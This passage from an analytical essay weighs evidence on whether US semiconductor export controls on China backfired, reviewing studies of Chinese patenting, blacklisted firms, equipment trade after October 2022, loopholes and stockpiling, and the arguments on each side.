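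bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) presented these results as proof of a backfire. They do show import substitution at work. But the $130 billion is a cost, and it would contribute to a backfire only if it weakened American companies' ability to innovate. Crosignani and colleagues found lower profits and fewer employees at the suppliers but no significant fall in their capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research spending and patents of 30 American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm.

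*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty chip companies, apparently the same one, while arguing that the controls gave the United States no lasting advantage. But healthy research spending at American and allied companies is not evidence of whether the controls held China back. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) does not settle whether the controls did harm, because it models a hypothetical loss of the whole Chinese market, and the actual controls were much narrower.

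### Comparing restricted firms with spared ones

Chinese companies file more patents almost every year, so a company that files more after losing an American supplier may just be following the trend. Economists therefore subtract the change at similar companies that kept theirs, a method called difference-in-differences.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, applied it to an American rule from 2007. BIS had proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it spared 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the spared ones. They estimated that the rule raised patent applications by 41.3 percent of their earlier level. The following numbers are invented, but they show how such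 an estimate comes about:

| Companies that had imported | Patents before | Patents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods | 100 | 191 | +91 |
| Spared goods | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Difference | | | +41 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the rule with all 91 extra patents, when 50 of them would have come anyway.

Research spending rose too, by 49.1 percent. Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by more than half, so the companies had not simply switched to other foreign suppliers. These findings are the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism the critics described.

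The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Their patenting moved in parallel before 2007, which supports this assumption. But China's 2006 plan started large state projects for technologies such as semiconductors, which were also among the restricted goods. BIS had chosen which goods to spare mainly by their military usefulness, and Beijing may have used a similar test when deciding what to subsidise, so Chinese subsidies could have produced some of the extra patents. Liu and colleagues adjust for location, state ownership, tariffs and trade, but this would not fully remove the effect of a national subsidy for particular technologies. When they matched each restricted company with a very similar spared one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in patents still was.

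They also found that patents related to the restricted goods rose by 361 percent among Chinese companies that supplied those goods. That percentage is large partly because the starting level was only about 0.02 patents per company per year, and the increase was 0.07. The tax records that identify these suppliers begin in 2014, so some of them may have entered the business only after the rule created an opening.

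A patent count also cannot show whether a company learned to make a product it could no longer buy. Liu and colleagues found that the number of patents officials later approved rose too, which suggests that the companies weren't merely copying foreign inventions, but an original invention can still be useless. Most of the goods these companies lost were easier to replace than an advanced lithography machine. A rule that leads thousands of manufacturers to do more research might do little for a fab that needs one particular machine.

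### Do blacklisted companies shrink or innovate?

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared blacklisted Chinese companies with similar ones that BIS had not blacklisted, using data on 149 companies from 2012 to 2024. Blacklisting cut companies' revenue by 58 percent and their workforce by 33 percent on average, but did not noticeably raise their risk of insolvency.

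The true effect could be larger or smaller. Of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list, the sample includes only companies that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after BIS listed them, so it misses any that closed quickly. But a company may have moved its business to a new affiliate that isn't on the list, in which case the loss in its accounts would exaggerate the damage.

Studies disagree about how blacklisting affects companies' innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that companies on the Chinese stock market applied for more patents and spent more on research after BIS blacklisted them. Albertson and colleagues list several studies with similar results, including *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). But *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues,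 2025) found that 182 blacklisted companies produced fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Cao and colleagues count an invention once even if the company files it in several countries, and they judge quality by how often later patents cite it. Zhang and colleagues study listed companies, which can raise money from investors for more research. Where companies file also matters. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American restrictions reduced Chinese patent applications in the United States by 9 to 40 percent, compared with applications at the European and international patent offices. A researcher who looked only at American patents could mistake a change in where companies file for a decline in invention.

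Cao and colleagues also found that patenting fell slightly at other Chinese companies in the same fields as the blacklisted ones and in fields that build on the blacklisted companies' technology. It rose modestly in fields whose technology the blacklisted companies use. This roughly fits import substitution in which Chinese toolmakers gained while the fabs and chip designers they supply suffered. The evidence for that is weak, though, because the study links fields by patent citations rather than sales.

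All these results concern blacklists of named companies, whereas the October 2022 controls applied to the whole country. A blacklisted company can lose orders to a Chinese rival that still has American machines, but under a national rule the rival loses access too. The 58 percent fall in revenue is therefore not an estimate of the effect on the Chinese chip industry as a whole.

### Trade after October 2022

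Bonnet and colleagues come closer to measuring what the controls caused. They used monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials. They compared exports affected by four rounds of American controls, including the October 2022 round, with exports of other goods or to other countries.

The controls reduced American chip exports to China by an estimated 21 percent, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Other producing countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The October 2022 round accounts for an increase of 28 percent and the round a year later for 74 percent. The European Union's exports rose most, by 139 percent, while Taiwan's fell.

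Bonnet and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that the controls led Chinese fabs to buy from other countries. This does not mean that American toolmakers lost $11.5 billion, because the increase in those purchases must include many ASML lithography machines, early purchases to beat the Dutch and Japanese restrictions, and shipments from American companies' own factories in Singapore, whose equipment exports to China rose by 94 percent.

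KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a South Korean report, seems to contradict this. It finds that the October 2022 controls cut China's equipment imports by 32.5 percent, with the largest decline in regions with advanced fabs and foreign-owned plants, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. The two results are compatible if Chinese fabs that make older chips bought enough extra equipment to outweigh the fall at advanced fabs. That would be close to what BIS intended, except that fabs can use many of the same machines to make both older and advanced chips.

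### Did anyone try the full policy?

The opposite difficulty is that much of what the controls were supposed to stop continued. Chinese companies had several legal and illegal ways to get what they needed, and most of these stayed open for a year or more:

| Source of supply | When it was available |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips just under the limits | The A800 until October 2023; later the H20, except between April and July 2025 |
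| Dutch and Japanese machines | With few new limits until mid-2023; some older ASML models until September 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Until December 2024 |
| Huawei's dies from TSMC, through an intermediary | Until about the end of 2024 |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | With few limits until November 2026 |
| Nvidia's H200, under licence | From early 2026 |

These sources have never all been closed at once. When the United States restricted rented chips in November 2026, it was already licensing exports of the H200.

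Advance warning weakened the controls further. CSIS reports that Huawei stockpiled enough American chips to meet several years of demand before officials closed the loopholes. Chinese fabs also stockpiled machines. A fab that unpacks a stored machine in 2027 will appear to have overcome the controls, even though it bought the machine before they applied.

The permitted chips were also useful. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent used H20s to power a large language model, using efficient software to get more out of weaker hardware.

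Smuggling is harder to measure. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* says that Congress had not increased BIS's budget since 2010, although the agency had far more to enforce. The blacklist identifies companies by address, so a restricted fab can pass equipment to an unrestricted one on the same site. Researchers know little about who owns China's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a database that covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing power, and notes that owners of smuggled chips have an extra reason to hide them.

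All this weakens the claim that the controls failed. A Chinese AI model trained on Nvidia chips, or a Huawei chip with a die from TSMC, shows that the rules had gaps, not that China could have managed without American technology.

But supporters can't blame every disappointment on the gaps. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that the gaps have a political cause. During the Cold War the federal government paid for most American research, so technology companies had little reason to fight export controls. Now businesses pay for 75 percent of it and many depend on sales to China, so they lobby until the government relents. If that is right, strict and stable controls were never realistic without some compensation for the companies, and the policy should be judged with its gaps included.

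The gaps also weaken the claim that the controls backfired. Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's A800 or H20, or rent better chips abroad, so Huawei was only partly protected from competition. If Huawei grew quickly anyway, state support and the worldwide boom in AI may explain more of its growth than the ban on Nvidia's best chips does.

Controls with gaps can also backfire by giving China a motive to build its own chip industry while still letting it buy the foreign machines to do so. A company may start replacing American suppliers because it expects a ban, as YMTC did in 2019, and gaps in the rules then let it import what it needs during the switch. Allen, who supports the controls, comes close to this argument when he writes that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

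### The strongest case on each side

The best argument against a backfire is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Allen argues that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own, and no one would expect the sales to keep it dependent. China's leaders also regard chips as a matter of national security, and they learned from the ZTE affair not to trust American suppliers. On this view, foreign sales would have helped China learn faster, and the controls took away parts, maintenance and advice without adding much to China's determination, which was already near its limit.

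The comparison is less convincing for companies than for governments. A navy buys what the government tells it to, but before the controls Chinese fabs largely ignored Beijing's wishes and bought the best machines they could get. The case for a backfire is strongest for these purchases. Beijing had been asking for Chinese equipment since at least 2006, but by 2021 Chinese toolmakers still had only 8 percent of the market. The controls then gave those toolmakers experience on the production lines of good customers such as YMTC and SMIC, which subsidies had not done.

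That argument is persuasive for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines were already good enough to use. It is much weaker for lithography and advanced inspection, where fabs kept buying foreign machines because there were hardly any Chinese alternatives. It also can't explain the Big Fund, SMIC's 7-nanometre process or the fabs that opened in 2023, all of which began before October 2022. The controls probably brought forward some of the growth in sales of Chinese equipment, perhaps by several years for particular machines, but no study has yet separated their effect from that of Beijing's purchasing rules.
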